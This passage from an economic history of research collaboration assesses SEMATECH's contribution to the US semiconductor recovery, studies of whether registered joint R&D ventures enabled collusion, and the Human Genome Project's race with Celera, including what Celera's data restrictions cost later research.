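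American chipmakers' share of the world market stopped falling around 1990 and rose from 34.9% to 36.5% in 1991. Within a few years, they had overtaken their Japanese rivals. GAO reported in 1992 that it was unclear how much of the improvement was due to SEMATECH, and AT&T warned that American companies usually gained share in recessions and lost it in recoveries.

The best evidence of SEMATECH's achievements comes from manufacturing yields. VLSI Research credited the consortium with narrowing Japan's lead in the share of chips that worked when tested on the wafer.

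| Working chips, % | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 60 | 67 | 74 | 80 | 84 |
| Japan | 75 | 79 | 81 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Japan's lead | 15 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The timing makes it doubtful that SEMATECH deserves this credit. Japan's lead shrank most between 1987 and 1989, when SEMATECH was building its factory and had only begun its work with suppliers. SEMATECH's improved machines were just starting to reach chipmakers in 1992. Members may have learned useful things from each other in the early years, but American companies must have been improving their factories for other reasons too. Irwin and Klenow found that the industry's profits also began to rise in 1988, before joint research was likely to have had much effect.

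Several other things were helping American chipmakers. In 1986 Japan promised in a trade agreement to stop selling chips abroad below cost and to help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan. The US Commerce Department calculated minimum prices for Japanese companies' memory chips every quarter. According to Dataquest, a firm that followed the industry, the department took the cost of materials and fabrication, added at least 10% for overheads, then added at least 8% of that total for profit. If materials and fabrication cost $2.00 a chip, a Japanese company could not sell the chip in America for less than about $2.38, even to get rid of a surplus.

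The price floors came too late for most American DRAM makers, which had already left the business, but they helped those that remained, Micron and Texas Instruments. They also hurt American computer makers, who paid more for memory. The promise of access to Japan probably helped American chipmakers as a whole more than the price floors did. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market grew from less than 10% in 1986 to about 20% at the end of 1992. Japan bought roughly a third of the world's chips, so a gain of ten points there equaled about three points of the world market. Most of that gain went to American companies.

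The exchange rate also moved in American companies' favour. A dollar bought about 240 yen in 1985 but only about 128 in 1988. A chip that cost 480 yen to make in Japan cost $2.00 at the 1985 rate and $3.75 at the 1988 rate. The president of VLSI Research told GAO that the two countries' costs of processing a wafer were about equal by 1992, mainly because of the stronger yen and Japan's higher costs for labour, land and finance. He gave some of the credit to American companies' better use of their equipment, an area SEMATECH had worked on.

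Meanwhile, South Korean companies, led by Samsung, were taking the DRAM market from Japanese chipmakers, roughly as the Japanese had taken it from American companies ten years earlier. This helps explain why Japan fell behind the United States, but not why American companies' own share rose.

American companies, above all Intel, led the market for microprocessors, the chips that run personal computers. Their advantage lay in design as much as in manufacturing. American chipmakers' output shifted toward these chips, which rose from 29% of shipments by value in 1995 to more than 46% in 2004, according to Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. Intel had begun the product line that dominated personal computers well before SEMATECH existed.

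SEMATECH was therefore probably a minor cause of the chipmakers' recovery. The evidence that it helped equipment suppliers is stronger. By 1992 some members had revised the purchasing plans that had alarmed SEMATECH in 1989. Motorola was planning a factory with almost 80% American equipment, most of which it had originally expected to buy abroad. Intel planned to buy an extra $150 million of American equipment and materials that it would otherwise have bought from foreign suppliers. Two members' plans are limited evidence, but comparing them with what the companies had originally intended comes closer to a counterfactual than market shares can.

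### GCA, a technical success that nobody bought

SEMATECH's most expensive attempt to rescue a supplier, the Massachusetts company GCA, failed. GCA had built the first stepper, a machine that prints circuits onto wafers. Its annual revenue passed $300 million in 1984, then halved in 1985 as the chip market slumped and GCA's machines kept breaking down. Chipmakers with idle production lines turned to Nikon and Canon. General Signal, an industrial conglomerate, bought GCA in 1988.

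GCA received an estimated $60 million to $80 million from SEMATECH over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback*. SEMATECH also bought 14 GCA steppers and placed them in four members' factories for testing. With this support, GCA developed a new stepper that many people in the industry thought was better than anything Nikon or Canon sold. SEMATECH used it in the January 1993 demonstration.

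Few companies bought GCA's stepper. Because of technical problems in 1990, GCA had lost contracts that would have brought in large orders by 1993, and some factory managers still remembered the breakdowns of 1985. Chipmakers also feared buying from a company that might soon close, since a stepper needs years of service and spare parts, and their reluctance made closure more likely. Tech Monitor reports that GCA lost about $7 million in the first nine months of 1992 and that General Signal wanted to sell it. General Signal found no buyer for the whole company and closed it in 1993.

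SEMATECH's members shared the cost of developing the stepper but had no agreement to share the risk of buying it. Each would benefit if an American supplier survived to compete with Nikon and Canon, but a member that bought GCA's machines would bear the whole cost if the company failed. The backers of U.S. Memories had faced much the same problem with their chip factory. SEMATECH's chief executive, William Spencer, said the consortium dealt in "manufacturing technology, not business" and had never tried to guarantee its suppliers' commercial success. That limit was sensible for a research organisation, but it left SEMATECH with no way to secure the supply of steppers its members said they needed.

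### The pace of new chip generations

In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a new goal of cutting the time between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two. Chipmakers achieved this after 1995. If each generation halves the cost of a transistor, the cost falls by about 21% a year on a three-year cycle and about 29% a year on a two-year cycle.

Flamm thinks SEMATECH's roadmaps helped cause this change. He notes that the 1984 cooperation law gave companies some legal protection while they agreed on dates, a practice that antitrust officials might normally distrust. He had helped design the Defense Department's policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, so he is not a neutral observer.

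Microprocessor prices, adjusted for performance, fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by about 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. Flamm attributes roughly half of the fall in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter cycle. The shorter cycle therefore accounts for between 8% and 17% of the total fall. He thinks this is an underestimate, because smaller transistors are also faster. Even 8% of such a steep fall was worth a great deal to computer buyers, but SEMATECH deserves credit for only part of it.

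It is unclear how large that part is. The industry's 1994 roadmap still assumed three years between generations, and chipmakers beat it by a year, so they were not simply following the published timetable. Competition also pushed them to move faster, because a chipmaker that slowed down while its rivals kept going would lose customers. Flamm reports that later calls to return to a three-year cycle went largely unanswered for this reason. The case for crediting SEMATECH is that no single company could have hurried dozens of suppliers at once. This seems right, and it makes the shorter cycle a more likely achievement of the consortium than the recovery in market share.

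### Extreme ultraviolet lithography and ASML

SEMATECH's members mainly wanted equipment they could use soon. The Defense Department had other interests, including lithography for later generations of chips and affordable small batches of specialised chips, according to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology. The most ambitious work on future lithography eventually went to a separate consortium.

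Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth of that used in the best earlier machines, and can print much finer circuits. Air and ordinary lenses absorb it, so an EUV machine must work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors. American national laboratories had studied EUV printing with public money, but their funding was running out in 1996. The following year Intel, Advanced Micro Devices and Motorola, all members of SEMATECH, formed a company, EUV LLC, and agreed to pay three of the laboratories about $250 million over three years to continue the work. Micron, IBM and Germany's Infineon joined later.

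The chipmakers needed a company to turn the research into a product. With GCA gone, the only American candidate was Silicon Valley Group, SEMATECH's other main lithography supplier, which was small and financially weak. Nikon was much stronger, but American officials objected to giving a Japanese company research from government laboratories. In 1999 they accepted the Dutch company ASML, after it promised to do research in the United States and use American components. ASML bought Silicon Valley Group in 2001.

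The laboratories finished a working prototype that year, but ASML and its suppliers took almost two more decades to make EUV machines fast and reliable enough for mass production. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC invested in ASML to speed up the work. ASML became the only company to sell EUV machines, and the makers of the most advanced chips now depend on them.

This was a failure for anyone who wanted an American lithography industry, but a success for the chipmakers that had paid for the early research, because they got a machine none of them could have developed alone. However, it gave them little lead over their competitors. TSMC, which had never belonged to EUV LLC, was using the machines in mass production in 2019, about four years before Intel.

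## The joint ventures registered under the American laws

SEMATECH was one of hundreds of ventures registered under the 1984 cooperation law or its 1993 extension. The total had reached 942 by about 2004, according to Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*. Economists know much less about most of these ventures than about SEMATECH or MCC, so they have mainly studied them as a group. They have asked why companies registered more ventures in some years than in others, and whether rivals used them to fix prices.

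### Who registered

Companies registered 785 ventures between 1985 and 1999, an average of 52 a year (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, *Collusion through Joint R&D*, 2010). New registrations rose almost every year until 1995 and then fell sharply. Majewski's total implies about 157 more by 2004, or roughly 35 a year. The monthly figures are less reliable than the trend because the Justice Department office that handled the notices closed for part of 1995 (Link, Paton and Siegel, *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity*, 2001). That December, just after the office finished reorganising, 24 notices appeared, more than in any other month between 1985 and 1998.

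The 785 ventures had 5,755 member companies. Duso and colleagues could match only 1,013 of these to a database of publicly traded companies, and most of the rest were small. Registered ventures therefore attracted many small companies, which SEMATECH never managed to do. Among the large companies, Chevron, Amoco, Exxon and Texaco each belonged to more than 70 ventures, and IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple to more than 20.

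Besides the required notice, 142 ventures sent the authorities their contracts, which Majewski read. Software was the most common single subject, with 19 ventures. Oil exploration and refining together accounted for 21, as did cars and car emissions. Only seven ventures worked on semiconductors, and one worked on cigarettes. The average venture had about seven companies. Universities took part in 31 ventures, and government agencies in 38.

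Registrations are a poor guide to how much research took place. The notices don't show how much the members spent, what they discovered, or whether they began work. Companies must report new members but not the end of a venture. Some registered groups mainly wrote technical standards. Other companies cooperated without registering, because they saw little antitrust risk or did all their business abroad. A fall in registrations may therefore mean that companies did less joint research, or only that they registered less of it.

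### Why registrations rose and then fell

Link and colleagues compared monthly registrations from March 1985 to December 1998 with several economic indicators. They found that companies registered more ventures when America's trade balance in high-technology products was poor. This fits the history of MCC and SEMATECH, whose founders feared Japanese competition. American companies' share of the world's high-technology markets rose from 29.2% in 1994 to 37.5% in 1998, and registrations fell.

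Public funding is another possible explanation. The Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program gave companies grants to develop technologies that were still far from being products. It made its first awards in March 1991. Its budget peaked at $512 million in 1995, the same year registrations peaked, and fell to $212 million by 1998.

Link and colleagues used a statistical test to look for a change in the pattern of registrations, without specifying a date in advance. The test dated the change to December 1991. They considered three possible causes, but only the new grants came early enough, since Bill Clinton was elected in November 1992 and the law was extended in 1993. After 1991, registrations also responded about eleven times as strongly to the trade balance as before.

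The grants probably encouraged some ventures, but the test relied only on timing, and other events around that time could have caused the change. Only 21 of Majewski's 142 ventures had links with the agency that ran the programme, so cuts in its budget can directly explain only part of the fall. Link and colleagues suggest that the programme also had indirect effects. Companies may have taken it as a sign that Washington supported joint research, and case studies provide some evidence that companies with grants later cooperated more on their own.

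### How competitors divided the work

Majewski used a statistical method to sort 128 of the contracts into groups with similar terms.

| Main feature of the group | Ventures |
|---|---|
| Members paid an outsider to do the research | 56 |
| Members did the research and licensed their existing patents to each other | 24 |
| Members could veto each other's licences to outsiders | 17 |
| Members' researchers spent time at each other's companies | 8 |
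| Each member did its own part and kept the rights to its results | 23 |

In the largest group, an outside company or research institute did the work, and the members almost always split the cost equally. Because members send no engineers of their own, this arrangement avoids the problem that crippled MCC, whose members sent their second-best engineers. Members also avoid paying twice for the same research, but they give up most of the chance to learn from each other, which members of the VLSI project and SEMATECH had valued.

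Direct competitors were the most likely to contract out their joint research. The chance of doing so was 47% in a typical venture and nearly 72% in one whose members competed one standard deviation more closely than average. Competitors were also less likely to exchange researchers, which only 19 of the 128 ventures allowed. The VLSI project's joint laboratory would have been an exception in the United States.

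Ventures linked to the Advanced Technology Program were less likely than others to contract out their research. Other things being equal, they were about 44 percentage points more likely to divide it so that each company worked on its own part and kept the rights to the results. The programme was meant to encourage companies to cooperate, but many of the ones it supported seem to have worked largely apart. Working apart can still be useful if each company makes a component that the others need.

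Majewski concluded that the 1984 law may have done less to spread knowledge between companies than Congress had hoped. Her evidence covers only 15% of registered ventures, perhaps those with the most cautious lawyers, although officials told her they knew of no reason to think these ventures were unusual. Contracts also don't record informal learning, such as the casual remarks that helped members of the VLSI project.

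### Did companies join research ventures to collude?

Price fixing is secret, so economists look for indirect signs of it. Goeree and Helland, in *Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?*, found one in a change to the Justice Department's leniency policy. Goeree published the final version in 2022 under the name Sovinsky.

Since 1978 the department had offered not to prosecute companies that reported their own price fixing, but it received only about one application a year. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, and possible for one that came forward later. It also protected the company's directors and employees. A year later the department extended the offer to individuals who reported price fixing on their own. It soon received more than one application a month.

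Under the new policy, a company that fixed prices had to worry that one of its partners would confess first. This made collusion riskier but did not change the value of joint research, so the policy should not have affected companies that joined ventures only for the research.

Suppose a venture costs Alder $3 million and gives it research worth $2 million. Alder would not join for the research alone. But if it expects to make another $2 million by fixing prices with the other members, it gains $1 million by joining. If the new leniency policy cuts the expected profit from price fixing to $500,000, Alder would lose money by joining, so it stays out. A company that values the research at $4 million joins either way.

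In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky applied this test to ventures registered between 1986 and 2001. She estimated how likely a company was to belong to each venture open to it in a given year, allowing for the company's size, research spending and other memberships.

| Industry | Usual chance of joining a given venture | Average fall after the policy change | Range of estimates |
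|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and semiconductors | About 1% | 41% | 21–90% |
| Telecommunications | 2–6% | 34% | 20–94% |
| Petroleum | 10–12% | 33% | 24–54% |

For a computer company, the 41% fall is small in absolute terms, from joining about ten of every thousand available ventures to about six. Sovinsky also chose these industries partly because they had a history of antitrust cases. When she combined companies from all industries, the fall was only 1.5% to 4%.

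The timing supports her explanation. When she tested for an effect as if the policy had changed in one of the surrounding years, she found almost none. The fall is also more striking because it came when the 1993 extension of the cooperation law should have encouraged companies to join.

But computer companies were also entering the internet boom in those years, and Congress deregulated telecommunications in 1996. In computers and petroleum, the fall came only after the second change to the leniency policy, around the time the Advanced Technology Program's budget began to shrink. Sovinsky therefore offers a different explanation from Link and colleagues for much the same decline, and neither study directly tests the other's explanation. Sovinsky accepts that she could not fully separate the effects of the leniency policy from those of other events.

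She also expected the policy to have the most effect on ventures whose members controlled a large share of their market, since these offered the best opportunity to raise prices. That was true in some computer markets, but across all industries such ventures became relatively more attractive after the change, which is hard to explain if companies had been joining them to collude.

Even if the leniency policy led fewer companies to join ventures, that would not prove that companies had been colluding. Honest companies might also have avoided meeting their rivals once a partner could gain by reporting a conversation that looked suspicious. Fines were rising too. The average criminal fine after 1996 was higher than the largest before 1995, which was $6 million. Sovinsky's results make it plausible that some companies joined ventures partly to collude, but they cannot show how many did.

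### What happened to members' market shares

Duso and colleagues looked for signs of collusion in companies' sales. Companies that collude usually produce less to raise the price, and outsiders respond by producing more. If a joint venture's research instead cuts its members' costs, the members should produce more and take customers from outsiders.

Suppose Alder, Birch and a third chipmaker, Cedar, can each make a chip for $40. The price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every thousand chips they sell in total. Each company produces the quantity that maximizes its profit, given what the others produce.

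| What Alder and Birch do | Price | Their combined market share |
|---|---|---|
| Compete without joint research | $55 | 67% |
| Cut their costs to $32 through joint research and still compete | $51 | 78% |
| Limit their output together, with no cost saving | $60 | 50% |

Duso and colleagues compared venture members with other American companies in the same industries from 1986 to 1999. Companies whose ventures included no direct competitors gained an average of 3.4 percentage points of market share, with a standard error of two points, so the true gain could be much smaller. Companies in ventures with direct competitors showed no clear change on average.

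The results differed when the economists counted all the competitors that a company met across its ventures. In 1999, for example, Chevron met nine of its 31 competitors this way, but no more than five in any one venture. The quarter of companies with the largest networks lost 2.8 percentage points of market share, about a sixth of their typical share, while those with small networks lost none. The economists estimated that the risk of collusion began when a company's ventures connected it with about 18% of its competitors. *Collusion through joint R&D* (2014), the journal version, kept the conclusion that large networks of competitors led to collusion and harmed customers.

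Members may have lost market share even if they never discussed prices. Those that shared results without joint budgets may have done less research, as in the model of Kamien and colleagues, and lost customers to outsiders. Duso and colleagues checked whether large networks were badly run, and found that companies in large networks of non-competitors gained market share. But sharing results with a company in another industry does not help a rival, so this check does not rule out reduced research among competitors.

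It is also unclear whether collusion would have been profitable. In the example, Alder and Birch earn $450,000 by competing but only $400,000 by limiting their output, because Cedar takes so many of their customers. With ten identical companies, at least nine would have to collude to gain anything. The large networks connected a company with 39% of its competitors on average. A smaller group can profit from colluding if its members are larger than the outsiders or sell distinctive products, but the two partial cartels that Duso and colleagues cite had about 60% and 75% of their markets.

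Companies that were already losing customers may also have been more eager to join ventures. Similarly, Link and colleagues found that total registrations rose when American high-technology trade was doing badly. Duso and colleagues tried to correct for this by using companies' past patents and size to predict which would join, but such corrections are rarely complete.

Other research makes the fear of collusion more credible. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Sigrid Suetens, cited by both Sovinsky and Duso and colleagues, cooperation on research made it easier to collude on prices. A 1988 study by John Scott, also cited by Sovinsky, examined all the registrations over an 18-month period and found that cooperation may have made markets less competitive. On balance, ventures between companies in different markets probably did little harm and some good. Large networks of direct competitors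 deserve suspicion, although the evidence against them is far from conclusive.

Sovinsky suggested that the authorities look more closely at ventures whose members have a large combined share of a concentrated market. That is sensible, and it would take little effort because the notices already name the members. But officials would have to compare each company's notices, since no single notice shows a network like Chevron's.

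### Lawsuits involving registered ventures

None of these studies counts the lawsuits against registered ventures. By 1993 the federal authorities had never challenged a joint production venture unless it also involved joint marketing. In guidelines issued in 2000 and since withdrawn, they said they would normally not challenge a research venture if at least three comparable, independent research efforts remained. Private plaintiffs have sued at least occasionally. Majewski cites *Addamax v. Open Software Foundation*, a 1995 case, as evidence that the law's limit on damages applies to private suits too.

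The cases that Sovinsky describes are mostly about sales, not research. Californian petrol station owners accused Equilon, a joint venture of Shell and Texaco, of fixing prices between 1998 and 2001. In a similar 2006 case, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the single price the venture had set for its owners' two brands. Another suit that year accused CITGO and Motiva, a related venture, of conspiring with oil-producing countries, but a court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction.

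In the largest case, the DRAM makers Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing prices and paid more than $732 million in fines. A fifth, Micron, avoided prosecution by applying for leniency. Sovinsky notes that these companies had taken part in various research ventures, and that Micron had been a member of SEMATECH. But Micron had announced that it was leaving SEMATECH before the department introduced its new leniency policy. Shared membership is weak evidence that the companies used research meetings to fix prices, especially since they had many other opportunities to meet.

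### Did the legal protection lead to more research?

The registrations cannot show whether antitrust fears had prevented joint research, because they began only after the 1984 law passed and nobody knows how many of the ventures would have gone ahead without it.

Majewski thinks the law encouraged companies and others to set up independent research organisations. Of the 19 examples she lists, 15 date from 1984 or later. Before then, she says, American research consortia were mostly in regulated industries such as gas and electricity, where officials controlled prices and collusion was less of a worry. However, she found some of her examples by searching the internet for the law's name, which would tend to turn up organisations formed after it passed. Many companies also had other reasons to cooperate in the 1980s, above all Japanese competition.

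Several facts suggest that the law's effect was modest. The government published 29 notices in the first two months of 1985, and Link and colleagues attribute the surge in February to cooperation that had begun before the law passed. They also tested whether the pattern of registrations changed when Congress extended the protection to production in 1993, and found no change. The number of ventures in Majewski's sample rose and fell over the years in roughly the same way as the number of research partnerships in an international database. If the same rise and fall happened abroad, the main cause cannot be American antitrust law, American grants or the leniency policy. But the comparison is rough, and American companies may account for many of the partnerships in the database.

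Link and colleagues were more positive. They thought the law was working as Congress intended, because companies registered more ventures when foreign competition was strong. But companies facing that competition might have cooperated without the law, and registering required so little that even companies that had never feared antitrust law had good reason to do it.

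## The Human Genome Project, Celera and the SNP Consortium

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded group of research centres, not an industry consortium, and its members were not competing to sell anything. It is a useful comparison because a private company, Celera Genomics, set out to do the same job in 1998, and for two years the pooled effort and its rival worked on the same task. During that period, ten competing drug companies formed an industry consortium, the SNP Consortium, which registered under the American cooperation law and gave its results away.

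The human genome is the sequence of about three billion chemical letters (A, C, G and T) in human DNA. It includes the genes, which carry instructions for making proteins, so it helps researchers find the causes of inherited diseases. The Human Genome Project formally began in 1990 as a 15-year effort and came to include the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and China, according to the review *Beyond the Human Genome Project*. Government agencies and charities paid for it, chiefly the American National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Energy and Britain's Wellcome Trust.

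### Two ways to sequence a genome

Sequencing machines in the 1990s could read only about 500 letters of a chromosome at a time, so scientists broke many copies of the DNA into random fragments, read them, and used a computer to join fragments whose ends matched. This method is called shotgun sequencing. Its main difficulty is that many long stretches of human DNA appear in nearly identical form in several places, so the computer cannot always tell whether two matching fragments are neighbours or merely look alike.

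The public project dealt with this in two steps. It broke the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters, called clones, and worked out their order, then used shotgun sequencing on each clone separately. A similar stretch elsewhere in the genome could not cause confusion, because it was in a different clone. Celera skipped the first step and broke up the whole genome at once. Genome Biology (2004) reports that Robert Waterston, one of the public project's leaders, compared the task to reassembling shredded Sunday newspapers. Celera shredded the whole pile, while the public project first cut the papers into sections.

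Celera put its fragments in order by reading both ends of longer pieces of known length, about 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 letters. Two reads from the ends of a 10,000-letter piece must lie about 10,000 letters apart in the genome, even if everything between them is a repeat. Celera's method seemed likely to be faster and cheaper, but nobody had yet used it on a genome as large and repetitive as the human genome.

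Both methods require reading the DNA several times over. If a team reads N fragments of L letters each from a genome G letters long, its coverage is

c = N × L / G

which is the average number of times it reads each letter. Because the fragments fall at random, the team reads some letters many times and misses others. It should expect to miss a share e^(−c) of the genome. Coverage of one misses 37%, coverage of three misses 5%, and coverage of five misses less than 1%.

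### The Bermuda rules

In 1996 the heads of the largest public sequencing centres met in Bermuda and agreed to put every assembled stretch of DNA longer than one or two thousand letters in public databases within 24 hours. Under the earlier American policy, laboratories had six months. John Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre in England, and Waterston, at Washington University in St Louis, had already released data immediately while sequencing the genome of a small worm. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data policies, quotes them as telling the American funding agency that the practice had been "well received".

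The centres wanted other scientists to start using the sequence at once, and some hoped to discourage patents on genes. Daily release also made it hard for a centre to hold back what it knew, as members of industrial consortia had often done. A centre that broke the rule could expect difficulty getting its next grant.

But the rules also let anyone use the data, including a competitor. Celera could download each day's public sequence and combine it with its own without having to give anything in return. It did not have to publish its own work daily, and its founder, Craig Venter, proposed to release data every three months. When the public scientists objected, he replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

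Celera released most of its data only in 2001, and on restrictive terms, which Williams (2010) describes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. Anyone could view the sequence on Celera's website or order it on a free DVD, but had to agree not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Academics could use it in their research and publish the results. A company that wanted to turn a discovery into a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory.

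### The race, 1998-2003

Celera announced in May 1998 that it would sequence the genome within three years, about four years before the public project planned to finish. Some people wondered whether taxpayers should keep paying for the public version. In response, the project asked for more money, set earlier deadlines and added an intermediate goal, a "working draft" that would cover most of the genome but leave gaps and errors to fix later.

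| Public project's plan | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | None | 2005 |
| October 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
| February 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | Announced June 2000 | April 2003 |

The boldest change came at a meeting in Houston in February 1999, when the centres had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, describes it in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (2001). He had worked out that the five largest centres might soon produce 36 million reads a year. At 500 letters a read, with three-quarters of the reads usable, that came to

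36 million × 500 × 0.75 / 3 billion = 4.5

One year's work would therefore give enough coverage for a draft. But some centres would have to increase their output tenfold within months, and in the project's experience, attempts to more than double or triple output in a year almost always failed.

The directors argued for most of the day and then agreed. They also gave up some independence. Regional groups had been choosing which clones to sequence, but a central programme now chose, tracked and distributed them. The five centres held a conference call every Friday and reviewed each other's output every month. By September 1999 they were well behind schedule, partly because the new sequencing machines worked badly at first, but by January 2000 the project's 16 centres were together reading a thousand letters a second, day and night. A common rival had made the centres cooperate more closely,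 much as fear of IBM had helped hold the VLSI project together.

In late 1999 the two sides discussed combining their data. The talks collapsed publicly in March 2000, mainly over how long Celera could control commercial use of the combined sequence. Celera wanted several years, but the public scientists could not accept long restrictions on data they had promised to give away. A merger would have saved some duplicated work, but it would also have ended the competition and might have put part of the public sequence under private control.

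The public project and Celera settled for sharing the credit. On 26 June 2000 they appeared together at the White House, where the public project announced its working draft of the genome and Celera announced its "first assembly". They published their papers in the same week of February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome, while the public project continued and declared its sequence finished in April 2003.

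### How much faster, and at what cost

Competition almost certainly brought the working draft forward. The project had no plans for one before Celera appeared. Five months later the project announced the goal, and the following February it moved the target date forward by about 18 months. Competition also gave the project a reason to hurry, because Celera could not sell any gene that the project published first.

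The effect on the finished sequence is less clear. The project completed it two years earlier than originally planned, but Collins denies that the centres had been working "in a relaxed fashion" before 1998. He concedes that Celera gave them an extra incentive, but says that most of the gains in speed came from the project's own earlier work. New sequencing machines also helped, some of which Celera's parent company made and sold to both sides. Collins had an interest in playing down his competitor's part. California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*, citing the New York Times, quotes an observer who praised both sides but had "no doubt" that Venter's entry had brought the sequence forward considerably.

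Both accounts are probably right in part. The new machines and the lessons of the pilot projects would have let the centres work faster even without Celera. Celera gave the centres a reason to use this capacity immediately, and gave governments a reason to pay for it. Competition from Celera plausibly brought the draft forward by a year or more. A gain of close to two years for the finished sequence would imply that the new machines contributed very little.

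Working quickly left the sequence less complete at first. The centres aimed to read each part of the draft only four or five times, compared with nine or ten times for finished sequence, and left many pieces in uncertain order. In a trial in the summer of 1998, half a dozen laboratories had found that they could answer most of their scientific questions with draft sequence, although it was harder to use. Researchers therefore got a useful draft early but had to wait until 2003 for a reliable version. This was worthwhile, but only because the public centres had committed themselves to finishing. Celera had met its commercial deadline and had little reason to spend more money on a sequence that its competitor was about to give away.

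### Did Celera do it alone?

The competition is a fair test of private research only if Celera's sequence was its own work. Its paper in Science presented the genome as the product of whole-genome shotgun sequencing. In nine months, Celera used 300 machines to read 14.8 billion letters, according to The Scientist's *The Celera paper*, enough to cover the genome about 5.1 times. But Celera also took the public project's sequence, cut it by computer into 550-letter pieces and mixed them with its own reads. It counted these pieces as covering the genome another 2.9 times, for a total of about eight.

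In 2002 Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander, another leader of the public project, argued that this had given Celera far more help than its paper suggested. The Scientist's *Shotgun strategies* summarises their case. Real fragments fall at random, so coverage of 2.9 would miss about 5.5% of the genome and leave the rest in a huge number of separate pieces. Celera's computer-made pieces were evenly spaced, so at the same coverage a new 550-letter piece began about every 190 letters and shared some 360 letters with the one before it. A computer could follow these overlaps to largely rebuild the public sequence that Celera had cut up. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* adds that the pieces reflected all the work behind the public data, which had coverage of 7.5.

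Mark Adams, a vice-president at Celera, told CBS News that the three scientists had "completely misrepresented the work that we did". Gene Myers, who had led the design of Celera's assembly software, and several colleagues published a reply the same year. They argued that the software had relied on Celera's own paired reads to order the genome and had not simply rebuilt the public sequence.

Later work gave Celera's method some support. In 2001 the company used improved software to assemble the mouse genome entirely from its own reads, and the result was better than either of the first human drafts. Istrail and colleagues then reassembled the human genome in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison* (2004), leaving out the shredded public sequence and using only Celera's reads and some short sequences from the ends of large clones. Waterston was not persuaded. He told *Genome Biology*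 that Celera had "not completed the experiment", because it had never turned such an assembly into a finished genome. After Celera used the method on the fruit fly, an academic laboratory spent two or three years trying to finish the assembly.

The critics therefore have the better case about the 2001 paper, which could not show that the method had worked without the public data because Celera had not tried it that way. But the method produced a good mouse genome, so Celera is more persuasive than its critics on the method itself. Celera was not an independent competitor. It could use several years of public work, so its nine months of sequencing do not show how quickly a company could have done the job alone. Similarly, the public project had a competitor after May 1998, so its record from then on does not show what pooled research would have achieved without one.

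### What Celera's restrictions cost later researchers

Celera's terms gave researchers a rare chance to measure what happens when a company restricts access to knowledge. Every gene in Celera's 2001 draft was due to become public by 2003, once the public project had sequenced it too. Customers knew this but still paid for access, and Venter said Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn had signed up because they did not want to wait two years.

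The economist Heidi Williams identified 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first, about 6% of the 27,882 then known. She compared them with other genes that became known in 2001. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each of the other genes. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

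This comparison is not quite fair, because the public project first targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease. The genes left for Celera were less promising on average, and scientists had written fewer papers about them before 2001. When Williams allowed for those earlier papers, the shortfall in later research and product development was roughly 20% to 30%.

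She then compared research on each gene before and after the gene became public. While only Celera had a gene, researchers published 0.11 fewer papers a year about it, a drop of about 45% from the average for all genes. The chance that anyone had found even a tentative link between the gene and a trait was 8.3 percentage points lower. Research increased in the first year after a gene became public and stayed higher, so scientists do not seem to have merely saved up their papers until the restrictions ended.

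Her third comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and there was no sign that it had chosen the more promising ones first. Once the later genes were also free of Celera's restrictions, they attracted as many new papers as the others, but knowledge about them remained about a year behind for the rest of the study, apparently because of the extra year of restriction.

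Williams thinks bargaining probably broke down between Celera and the companies that might have bought licences. Suppose a diagnostics company expects to earn $10 million from a test that will cost $7 million to develop. Both sides would gain from a $2 million licence. But if Celera believes the test will cost only $4 million to develop, it may insist on $5 million, and the company will give up or wait. Academic scientists could use the data without paying, but they had to accept Celera's terms and could not share the sequences freely with colleagues.

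The restrictions may not explain the whole gap. Once the public project had sequenced a gene, it also appeared in the databases that biologists used every day, which made it easier to find as well as free to use. Scientists who avoided a Celera gene may also have studied another gene instead, in which case not all the missing papers were lost to science. Williams's simplest comparison, which does not adjust for the genes' earlier promise, implies 1,400 fewer papers and 40 fewer diagnostic tests if no such switching occurred.

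Williams points out that her results also do not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Losing two years of research on 6% of genes is roughly equivalent to delaying research on all genes by six weeks. Celera's entry probably brought the whole sequence forward by more than that, in which case its net effect was good. This estimate treats all genes as equally important, but Celera's seem to have been less important than average, which makes the loss smaller still. Society could have had both speed and open access, however. Williams suggests that a government or charity could have paid Celera for its sequence and released it at once. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011) makes the same point in a summary of her work.

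### Why gene patents seem to have done less harm

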